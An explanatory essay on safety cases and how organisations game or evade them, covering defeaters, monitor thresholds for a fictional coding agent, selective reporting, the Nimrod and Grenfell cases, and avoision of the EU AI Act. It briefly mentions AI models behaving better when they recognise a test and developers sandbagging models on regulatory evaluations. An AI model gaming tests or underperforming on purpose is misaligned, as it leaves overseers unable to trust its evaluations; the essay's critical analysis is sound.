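# Safety Cases and How Organisations Game or Evade Them

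## What a safety case is and where it depends on the organisation

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft have written them for decades, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have been adopting the method since about 2024. The organisation that writes the case nearly always wants to use or sell the system, which gives it a reason to slant the argument or avoid making one.

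### The definition and the parts

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), which engineers mostly call Defence Standard 00-56, gives the usual definition of a safety case. It describes a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". A safety case for a helicopter on training flights therefore does not show that the same helicopter is safe in a sandstorm.

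The standard also defines "safe" to mean, roughly, that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Engineers call that level of risk ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The standard's definition of a "system" can include personnel and procedures along with equipment and software, so a claim about what staff will do may belong in the safety case as much as a claim about a valve.

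*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety case into four parts. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those arguments. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, and whoever writes the case has to persuade them otherwise.

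The argument is usually written as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a team that wants to claim its testing process is sound. The team offers three subclaims: the oracle (whatever the testers use to judge whether an outcome is correct) is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software they tested is the actual software. Each subclaim needs evidence or further subclaims beneath it. Even if all three hold, the claim does not follow until somebody also shows that nothing else could spoil the testing. Bloomfield and Rushby call that extra claim a side condition. They want authors to supply one wherever the subclaims would otherwise only suggest the conclusion, because doubts can go unnoticed in those steps.

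A specific doubt which, if correct, would sink a claim or the step that leads from it is a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim false. An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater grants the premises and finds a gap between them and the conclusion. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for inadequate evidence too, so the vocabulary isn't fully settled.)

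Suppose the evidence for the oracle is that it did well on the previous version of the system. That sounds fairly strong until someone asks whether the requirements have changed since. If they have, the oracle might have passed that check whether or not it can judge the new version. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a measure from Kemeny and Oppenheim to express the problem:

weight of evidence = (P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

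Here P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e|¬c) is the probability if c is false. A result near 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim. A result near 0 means the evidence is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and a result below 0 means it counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby generally don't recommend putting numbers in. They think an informal "low" or "high" already gives most of the benefit.

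They also accept less than certainty, provided the author has looked hard for defeaters, knows which doubts remain and has made a conscious decision about each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) turns this into a test of completeness, in which the top claim has no support until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. However, whoever accepts a doubt has a job and a deadline, and these can influence the decision.

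### Who writes it and who signs it

In British defence, the contractor writes the case on behalf of a Duty Holder, the person in the ministry responsible for managing the system's safety. Under the ministry's current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a project safety committee reviews the contractor's work, as does an Independent Safety Auditor on some projects. They "agree" the document, which means only that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know. The project member with delegated responsibility for safety then "authorises" it, and so accepts the risk. A regulator may also have to approve it, but the project remains responsible.

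The people in this chain sign a Safety Case Report, which summarises the case at one moment, rather than approving the whole body of evidence. ASEMS expects the approver to want an executive summary even of that report, so the people with the most authority depend on the most condensed version, usually written by the contractor. ASEMS also calls for people to try to refute the case throughout the system's life, and it treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion, but a contractor with a delivery date has little reason to reach that conclusion unprompted.

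For AI, Buhl and colleagues describe a shorter chain. The developer writes the case, an internal team or an outside auditor reviews it, and the board or a regulator decides. Customers and the public rely on the result but have no part in the process. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a good case may no longer show that anyone, including the decision-maker, understands the system. It used to be decent evidence that at least the people who wrote it did, but releases are now faster and AI can generate the paperwork. They propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement of what they do and don't understand, in a form that others can test.

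### Goals and rules

A safety case is an operator's argument that its own approach achieves a safety outcome set by the regulator, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Operators have to make this argument under goal-setting regulation. Prescriptive regulation instead gives them specific rules to follow, such as how thick a wall must be or at what pressure a valve must open.

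Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. In the 1970s Parliament replaced a patchwork of prescriptive safety law with broad goals in the Health and Safety at Work Act. That Act didn't require safety cases, but Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, a consultancy's account, traces the modern regime to its principle that "those that create risk are best placed to manage it". In the same decade, engineers began to insist on an explicit argument linking design and tests to safety, and in the 1990s they developed notations for drawing it. Regulations introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas in 1992. By the time of the 2007 defence standard, the method was familiar and had serious critics. Sujan et al. (2016) report the criticism that poor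 safety-case practice had contributed to accidents by encouraging a "tick-box" attitude.

AI developers took up the method in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a programme of safety case "sketches" that year, using the word because nobody yet knew how to write a full case for models much more capable than existing ones. AISI took its definition from the defence standard, and the kinds of evidence it expected to see included evidence about the organisation within the AI company. Anthropic used the same definition in its own 2024 sketches. Google DeepMind has since published a case, and OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026.

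Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety tradition, think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. They point out that aircraft engineers call a plane safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in a test. The AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues surveyed rely heavily on evidence gathered around deployment. If they are right, these cases depend a great deal on whoever chose the tests.

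The author of a safety case also chooses the system's boundary, how to measure risk, how to structure the argument and which evidence to include. Under fixed rules, the regulator makes most of those choices. Goal-setting regimes leave them to the author so that engineers can fit the argument to an unusual system, but a manager who has already announced a launch can use the same freedom. Each choice can bias the case towards acceptance without anyone breaking a rule.

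Buhl and colleagues say it is unclear whether safety cases are easier to game overall than rules, since rules have loopholes and a reviewer who works by judgement may let a weak case through. They still favour safety cases for the riskiest AI systems, partly because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. That gap is a fair reason to make developers do the explaining, but it would also make it hard for a regulator to notice what they had left out.

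### The coding agent

Take a fictional firm that has built a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs code with little supervision. The firm deploys it on customers' live software and argues that the risk is acceptable because:

1. tests show a low rate of harmful actions;
2. a monitor flags the harmful actions that remain;
3. staff act on alerts within an hour.

The one-hour response is an organisational premise, a claim about what people or departments will do. The Ministry of Defence lets its contractors rely on human factors like this only after they have tried to eliminate the hazard and then to reduce the risk through engineering. The firm's evidence will probably be a rota, a written procedure and perhaps a drill, but all of these can exist even if nobody checks the queue on a Sunday night. Where evidence cannot replace an assumption, ASEMS sensibly advises having the people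 with direct knowledge review it early, which here means the night shift.

An hour may also be too long. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a similar scenario, in which a fictional robotics company uses a coding agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They raise three timing challenges to the claim that the company can take the agent down: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capability while the claim still stands, and code that has already shipped in products.

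The test results and the monitor both depend on staff decisions, although they look like technical matters. Staff choose the test tasks, and if these are short and tidy and give the agent no access to anything valuable, even a dangerous agent will probably look fine. If a safe agent would score well 95% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time, Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure gives a good result a weight of 0.05/1.85, or only about 0.03. If the tasks included real credentials and real temptations, so that a dangerous agent scored well only 20% of the time, the same result would have a weight of about 0.65. Both results would appear in the written case as "a low rate of harmful actions".

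Someone also sets the monitor's threshold. In an invented example, an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. At a cautious threshold, the monitor catches 95 of the harmful actions but also flags 2,000 harmless ones, making about 2,100 alerts. Staff can handle only 600 a day, so by mid-morning they can no longer keep the promise to answer each alert within an hour. If someone raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 400 harmless actions, it catches 60 harmful ones, and staff answer all 460 alerts within the hour. But 40 harmful actions a day now raise no alert, up from five.

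The firm could now write a safety case saying that the monitor caught 95% of harmful actions and that staff respond within an hour. Each figure was accurate when measured, but the first comes from January, at the old threshold, and the second from March, at the new one. Unless the case gives the threshold for each figure, a reader can't tell that the two were never true at the same time.

### Error, motivated reasoning, gaming and evasion

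A firm might produce that document in several ways. The simplest is honest error, where the engineer who raised the threshold in March didn't know that the safety team was still quoting January's figure. A competent reviewer who asked for the settings would probably clear up the mistake in an afternoon.

Motivated reasoning is harder to correct, because the people doing it believe what they write. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias among the ordinary sources of doubt about a case. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto an exposed hot pipe, and the deeper causes to organisation and management. The Nimrod had a safety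 case, but according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, people widely assumed the aircraft was already safe, so the work became a paperwork exercise and missed the danger of fire. The official review also mentioned cynicism, so some of those involved may not have believed what they wrote.

Gaming means meeting the stated test or wording while defeating its purpose. A manager at the coding-agent firm does this by raising the threshold the week before the auditors measure response times, knowing what the change will do. *Defeater Cards* (2026) notes that people can manipulate even quantitative measures of confidence to give an illusion of rigour. AI models can also game tests, for instance by behaving better when they recognise one, but the subject here is the conduct of organisations.

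Error, motivated reasoning and gaming can all produce the same sentence in a safety case. They differ in what the staff knew and wanted, which a safety case seldom records. When a firm evades the requirement, there may be no safety case at all. If the law requires one for every new model, the firm can break the law, or it can describe its next agent as an update to the last one and file nothing.

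## How the argument and its evidence are distorted

People writing a safety case make choices at every stage, from defining the harm to dealing with the remaining hazards, and a manager who wants a launch can deliberately bias any of them. Probably more often, the bias is unintentional, and the choices all favour the same conclusion because everyone involved expects to find the system safe.

One source of distortion is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes and scrutinising it too lightly. Motivated reasoning is a similar bias towards what a person wants to be true. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that looks reasonable. A safety case is a justification of this kind, and a large company can pay many people to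 write one.

The usual tree diagram may make things worse. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned engineers that the diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people writing a safety case start with "the system is safe" at the top and work down to whatever supports that claim.

### Choosing the harm and the boundary

The coding-agent firm's claim of a low rate of harmful actions depends on what it counts as harmful. Suppose the team counts deleting a customer's data but not copying a password into a log file. Even if the testers are careful and their figure is correct, customers' passwords could still leak. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because software can easily detect deleted data but may well miss a leaked password, and a busy team will drift towards counting the harm it can measure. Changing the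 definition after seeing the first results is harder to excuse.

The team also chooses how much to claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares two strategies. A developer can claim with fairly low confidence that its system poses no cyber risk, or claim with higher confidence that the chance of harm above a certain size is below some percentage. Both are legitimate, but an executive who sees "95% confident" on a slide may not ask which claim the number refers to. Published standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigour a given risk requires. Frontier AI had no such standard when the paper appeared in 2025, so developers decided for themselves when they had done enough.

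The firm also chooses where to draw the boundary of the system its safety case covers. It might include only the model and the monitor, or it might add the customers' other software, the night-shift staff and the training that made the agent behave as it does. Feakins and colleagues found that AI safety cases tend to concentrate on deployment, so the firm has usually built the model and spent the money by the time the argument begins.

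The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, drawing on an article by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, describes what tends to happen when a team starts its safety argument late. If analysis of the finished design reveals a problem, the team can redesign the system, which it often can't afford, or restrict how people use it. Otherwise it can write, even in good faith, what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", along the lines of "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...".

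### Choosing the tests and how hard to push

A firm can't let its AI agent wreck a live system to see whether it would. It has to use a proxy, a test that stands in for the real thing, and someone then has to argue that a good result on the proxy means the agent is safe in use. That argument is easy to leave out, and readers can't challenge it if nobody writes it down. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

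The amount of testing matters as much as the type. The agent in the earlier example took 100 harmful actions in every 100,000, or one in a thousand. If the team samples 100 actions at random, it has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing harmful (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If it samples 3,000, the chance falls to about 5%. The number of actions sampled largely determines whether the team sees any harm, but a team that sees none can truthfully write "we observed no harmful actions" with either sample size.

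A reader who knows the sample size can correct for this. With 95% confidence, seeing no harm in 100 actions rules out only harm rates above about 3%, while seeing none in 3,000 rules out rates above about 0.1%.

Too little effort on each attempt is harder to correct for. Testers decide how much to help the agent with better prompts, extra tools and repeated tries, a process AI researchers call elicitation. A customer with a month may get behaviour out of the agent that a tester with one afternoon never saw. Confirmation bias alone can lead testers to do too little, because a clean result feels like a natural place to stop. A manager who tells testers to leave out the extra tools because the agent might fail the test with them is gaming it.

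### Choosing which results to report

Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 30% of the time. A reviewer initially thinks the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe system is three times as likely to pass (0.9/0.3 = 3), so after one pass the reviewer should be 75% confident that the system is safe.

Now suppose the firm may test four versions of its agent and report a pass if any of them passes. The chance of having a pass to report is:

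- if the system is safe, 1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999;
- if it is unsafe, 1 − 0.7^4 = 0.7599.

The ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, has dropped from 3 to about 1.32, so the reviewer should be only about 57% confident. With ten versions instead of four, that would fall to about 51%, and the pass would be almost no evidence. A reviewer who hasn't heard about the other versions will still be 75% confident.

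The calculation assumes that the four versions are either all safe or all unsafe, and that once we know which, their test results are independent. In practice, versions of one agent given the same tasks would tend to pass or fail together. If they always did, four tests would provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio would stay at 3. Most firms probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

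If the firm disclosed every run, the reviewer could do better than get back to 75%:

| Passes out of four | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

The most likely outcome for an unsafe system is exactly one pass, which happens 41% of the time. Reviewers who saw all four results would be almost certain that a system with only one pass was unsafe. If the firm reports only "a pass", they can't distinguish that system from one that passed all four.

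This can happen without anyone planning it. An engineer who sees the agent fail may suspect a bug in the test software and rerun the test up to three more times, stopping as soon as the agent passes. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting a pass is the same as if the engineer had planned the reruns to get one. Bugs often do cause failures, so the habit is hard for outsiders to criticise. The engineer would avoid biasing the result only by looking just as hard for bugs when the agent passed.

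*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site let some developers test several versions in private and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the paper's conclusions and said it isn't unfair for one developer to submit more variants than another. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

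The Arena measures which models people prefer, not how safe they are, and there is nothing sinister about trying many versions and releasing the most popular. But the paper shows that when large developers could test in private and choose which score to publish, they did. A firm that had to meet a safety threshold would have a stronger reason to do the same.

### The fire tests behind Grenfell

The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) describes deliberate versions of several of these distortions. The fire killed 72 people in a west London tower block in June 2017. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. Customers relied on these companies' fire tests much as they would on a safety case, although the companies weren't writing safety cases.

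Arconic made the panels, which builders could either rivet flat or fold into "cassettes". Its tests from 2005 onwards showed that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the flat panels, and the inquiry found that it hid this from the market. Celotex made most of the insulation. It got its product through a large-scale test in 2014 by putting fire-resistant boards at critical points in the test wall, then left the boards out when it described the test wall in its marketing. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, kept relying on a 2005 test after it had changed its product, even though the new version had done very badly in later tests.

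In the terms used above, Arconic selected its results, Celotex altered the proxy and Kingspan used evidence about a different system. Arconic denied misleading anyone. Kingspan acknowledged "historical failings" but said they hadn't caused the tragedy. An engineer might forget to update an old test result, as the coding-agent firm did with its January figure, but confirmation bias seems unlikely to explain why someone would install fire-resistant boards.

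### The Nimrod safety case

Once the results are in, the authors must deal with any hazards that remain open. For the Nimrod aircraft, they did so only on paper. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the aircraft's loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The hot pipe that lit the fuel was an air duct in a bay low in the fuselage. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. If so, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual points out, no part had to fail, since the valve that released the fuel and the duct that lit it both worked as designed. The fire could have happened even if the ground crew did everything right. Finding the flaw required analysing the design, and from 2002 new regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case for that sort of purpose.

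The executive summary, available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, divides the blame among three organisations. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the safety case, in effect checking the work of its own predecessor companies, which had introduced the design flaws between about 1969 and 1989. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third phase, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

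The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" rested on 30 years of successful flying. A long record is worth something, but the aircraft and its use had changed over that time. British Aerospace had added permanent refuelling equipment in 1989, the RAF had begun flying the fleet much harder from the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. The fleet had also lost at least three aircraft to other causes. The assumption turned the project into what Haddon-Cave called archaeology. As Human Factors 101 explain, the authors dug out old design documents when they should have been doing fresh analysis. (He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to discourage the assumption, but the government refused, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).)

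The manual lists some of the resulting errors. The safety case said the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but there wasn't one. It said the duct was used only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely ran it in flight for extra air conditioning. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had suffered 30 such leaks a year as far back as 1988. It also missed a valve just outside the bay, even though crews had seen fuel escape from it during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and re-enter through the joints.

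All these errors made the aircraft look safer than it was. If they had been random, some should have made it look more dangerous, though an inquiry into a fatal fire would naturally focus on errors that hid danger. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods could probably have corrected most of the errors. But Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the case and that very few there knew it existed. The full case could be accessed only through one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

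BAE finished its part with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Many had only a vague recommendation for further work beside them. The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both open and unclassified. An author can honestly report unfinished work, but at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained.

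The ministry's team, the customer, didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, its adviser, signed off the work without having read any of them. The ministry's team then had to assess the remaining hazards itself, and it marked H73 as "Tolerable". A duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the case was still unfinished. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

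On his account, BAE intentionally kept silent at the handover. The "Tolerable" rating probably wasn't a deliberate deception. The ministry had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case, and the organisation above the project team was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Somebody short of time who already believed the aircraft was safe could have given that rating sincerely. The shared belief also made BAE's concealment easier, because a customer worried about the aircraft would have asked to see the list of open hazards.

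BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly, in a reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

### What German banks told their regulators

The distortion in the Nimrod and Grenfell cases came to light because people died, so we can't use them to judge how common it is. Banking has better statistics, because borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare a bank's own risk estimates with what happened.

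Under rules Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use its own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. A lower estimate generally let the bank fund less of the loan with its shareholders' money, so optimistic estimates were profitable. Banks moved their loans onto the new system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, could compare loans under the models with loans still under the older, fixed rules.

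"The Limits of Model-Based Regulation" found that banks systematically understated the risk of loans they assessed with their own models. A 2016 version of the paper put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that predicts a default rate of 1% and gets 2% has missed half its risk. Banks that had more to gain from understating the risk did it more, which is difficult to explain as honest error. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so somebody in the bank seems to have known that they were riskier.

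That doesn't prove that the modellers lied, because the people who set interest rates may have known things the modellers didn't know or didn't ask about. But it is the strongest measured evidence that organisations understate their own risks when a regulator relies on their estimates, and it comes from models that supervisors had approved. Nobody could run the same check on an AI developer that claimed the chance of a catastrophe was below one in ten million per year, because there would be no series of catastrophes to count.

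### Developers' evaluation reports

Outsiders can check whether a developer's published results support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, looked at reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). The models often did well on tests of dangerous biological and cyber skills, but the companies usually didn't explain why these results still meant the models were safe. He also thought the testers were getting less out of the models than they could, and that the companies disclosed too little for anyone to tell how much less.

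A missing explanation doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong, and developers have good reason to keep some details of weapons-related tests private. Some developers have also taken precautions when their evidence was inconclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter protections in its safety framework (its published policy on testing and responding to risks), saying that it hadn't established whether the model needed them but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risk for its ChatGPT agent that July. Stein-Perlman's criticism is strongest where a company decided that a model was below a danger threshold and didn't say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

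The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more generally that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers preparing a proper safety case gather evidence about risk throughout development, and that only a badly done one becomes "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. This seems to describe good practice correctly, but a developer that starts its argument shortly before launch will have trouble following that practice.

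Even a careful team could greatly overstate its confidence in a safety case by being slightly too optimistic about each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with seven components, treating them as independent and all necessary. On those assumptions, 95% confidence in the overall claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. If only 95% confidence in each were justified, overall confidence would be about 70% (0.95^7 ≈ 0.70). Overstating confidence in each component by about four percentage points would therefore raise the overall figure from 70% to 95%.

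## How organisations get around the rules that require a case

A firm doesn't need to distort its safety case if it can avoid having to write one. The coding-agent firm could produce an honest case for the agent it released in January, with the monitor's threshold beside every figure, and reviewers would find nothing wrong with it. The firm could then decide that the rule requiring a case doesn't apply to the agent it releases in June, doesn't apply yet, or applies only to the version customers use.

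The rule that requires a safety case may be a law or part of the firm's own safety framework. A firm can try to work around the wording of either, but it can also rewrite its own framework.

### Between avoidance and evasion

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is legal, from evasion, which isn't. Avoision is conduct in between that follows the letter of a law but defeats its intent. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for opportunities for avoision in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. For the riskiest systems, the Act requires risk management, testing and documentation that serve many of the same purposes as a safety case, though it doesn't require one by name.

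They count a strategy as avoision only if it passes three tests:

1. It complies with the letter of the Act.
2. It runs against the Act's intent.
3. It makes economic sense for the firm, for instance by cutting the cost of compliance.

That cost can be as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17% on top of development costs, according to estimates that Yew and colleagues cite. Heavy fines discourage firms from simply ignoring the Act.

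Intent is the easiest of these to argue about. The Act is supposed to promote innovation as well as protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a firm that relabels a product as research can claim to be doing what legislators wanted. Compliance with the letter of the Act is also uncertain, because no court had interpreted it when Yew and colleagues wrote. Some of the strategies they describe may turn out to be plain breaches. They call the strategies hypotheses, and they rely heavily on precedents from other fields because they had found little documented avoision of the Act.

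### Three ways out of the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort the strategies by how much of the Act a firm would escape. A firm outside the Act's scope escapes all of it, one that qualifies for an exemption escapes all or some of it, and one that falls into a milder category has lighter duties.

Organisations can avoid rules by staying outside their scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals. The resulting plants had similar qualities but weren't technically "genetically modified", so the rules didn't apply. The EU AI Act covers systems that are "machine-based" and work with some autonomy. Yew and colleagues imagine a firm adding a human "veneer" to avoid it. The firm could put a person between the AI and the outcome and argue that its system only gives advice.

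The coding-agent firm could try this by hiring someone to approve every action. Its agent takes 100,000 actions a day, so in an eight-hour shift that person would have to approve three or four a second. Even ten people would have less than three seconds per action. The agent would be about as dangerous as before, so this would count as avoision. A reviewer with enough time and the authority to refuse might make the agent safer, and then the firm would have done roughly what the law intended.

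A firm could also try to keep its AI outside the EU. The drafters anticipated this and extended the Act to foreign providers whose output is intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues think a firm might still pass that output through a human decision-maker abroad and claim that only the human's decision reached the EU. This is also hypothetical, but Google made a related argument when it was sued under an Illinois biometric privacy law, saying that the law didn't cover processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case.

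Japan's whaling is probably the best-known abuse of an exemption. International rules allowed whaling for scientific research, and Japan killed about 330 whales a year on that basis. The AI Act exempts systems that a firm develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A firm could move work into its research division, expecting some of the data or models to be used in products later, and deliberately avoid finding out when they are. Nobody has shown a firm doing this to escape the Act, although research-only datasets have been used commercially. Yew and colleagues also expect abuse of the exemptions for open-source AI. A developer might publish a model under a restrictive licence, or one so expensive to run that hardly anyone else can use it.

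Yew and colleagues give a historical example of exploiting categories from the car industry. By their account, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck because American environmental rules were looser for light trucks than for passenger cars. But light trucks were subject to an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats.

A developer might do something similar with the Act's compute threshold. The Act puts a general-purpose model in a stricter "systemic risk" category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 4 × 10^25 operations, keeps it in-house, and uses its answers to train a smaller one (distillation). The smaller model's own training takes 8 × 10^24 operations. If regulators count only those operations, the smaller model is at 80% of the threshold,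 though it may perform nearly as well as the large one. The figures and the motive in this example are invented, and developers routinely distil models because small models are cheaper to run.

Yew and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a developer trains its model to do badly on the tests that would put it in the stricter category. They compare this to the devices Volkswagen installed to cut its cars' emissions during testing. The comparison doesn't fit their taxonomy well, because Volkswagen broke the law, and a developer who rigged a legally required test might well be breaking it too.

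Loopholes may be an inherent feature of written law, and exploiting one occasionally leads to useful innovation. Mutation breeding might be an example, if the crops it produced were no more dangerous than ordinary ones.

### Loose wording and self-made judgements

AI developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and the developers interpret them themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't define "sufficiently". The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new text for its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its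 sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks can be read in two ways. It requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model, meaning large-scale use by the developer's own staff or systems. OpenAI's description of the risk, however, refers to models that also have "long-range autonomy", which roughly means they can carry out a long attack without human direction. A strict reader would require the safeguards for every High cyber model, but a manager in a hurry could conclude that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them. OpenAI also places this kind of autonomy among capabilities that need more research, so it might be hard to prove the manager wrong.

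OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The company's top leadership appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

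A firm can use this freedom cautiously. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its own rules would probably have allowed it to wait for firmer evidence.

At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had not written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. There is a decent reason to wait, since detailed safeguards against capabilities nobody has seen would be partly guesswork. But OpenAI would then be writing the conditions for ending the halt while it had a valuable model on hold.

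### Exceptions for competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both make their promises depend partly on how their competitors behave. OpenAI has a duty to have safeguards but may relax it if a competitor behaves badly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, includes no unconditional duty to pause, but the company takes on a duty to pause if it is clearly ahead or if its competitors behave well.

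| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will; or it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
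| What follows | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area | Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead; in the second scenario, until it matches the competitors' risk reduction |
| Limits | OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor | Anthropic judges from the evidence it has whether either scenario applies |
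| Reason given | The competitor's release raises the baseline risk and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace |

"Highly capable" here means, for now, that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

Anthropic's two scenarios leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of one another and one competitor is careless, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. This looks like the normal state of the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

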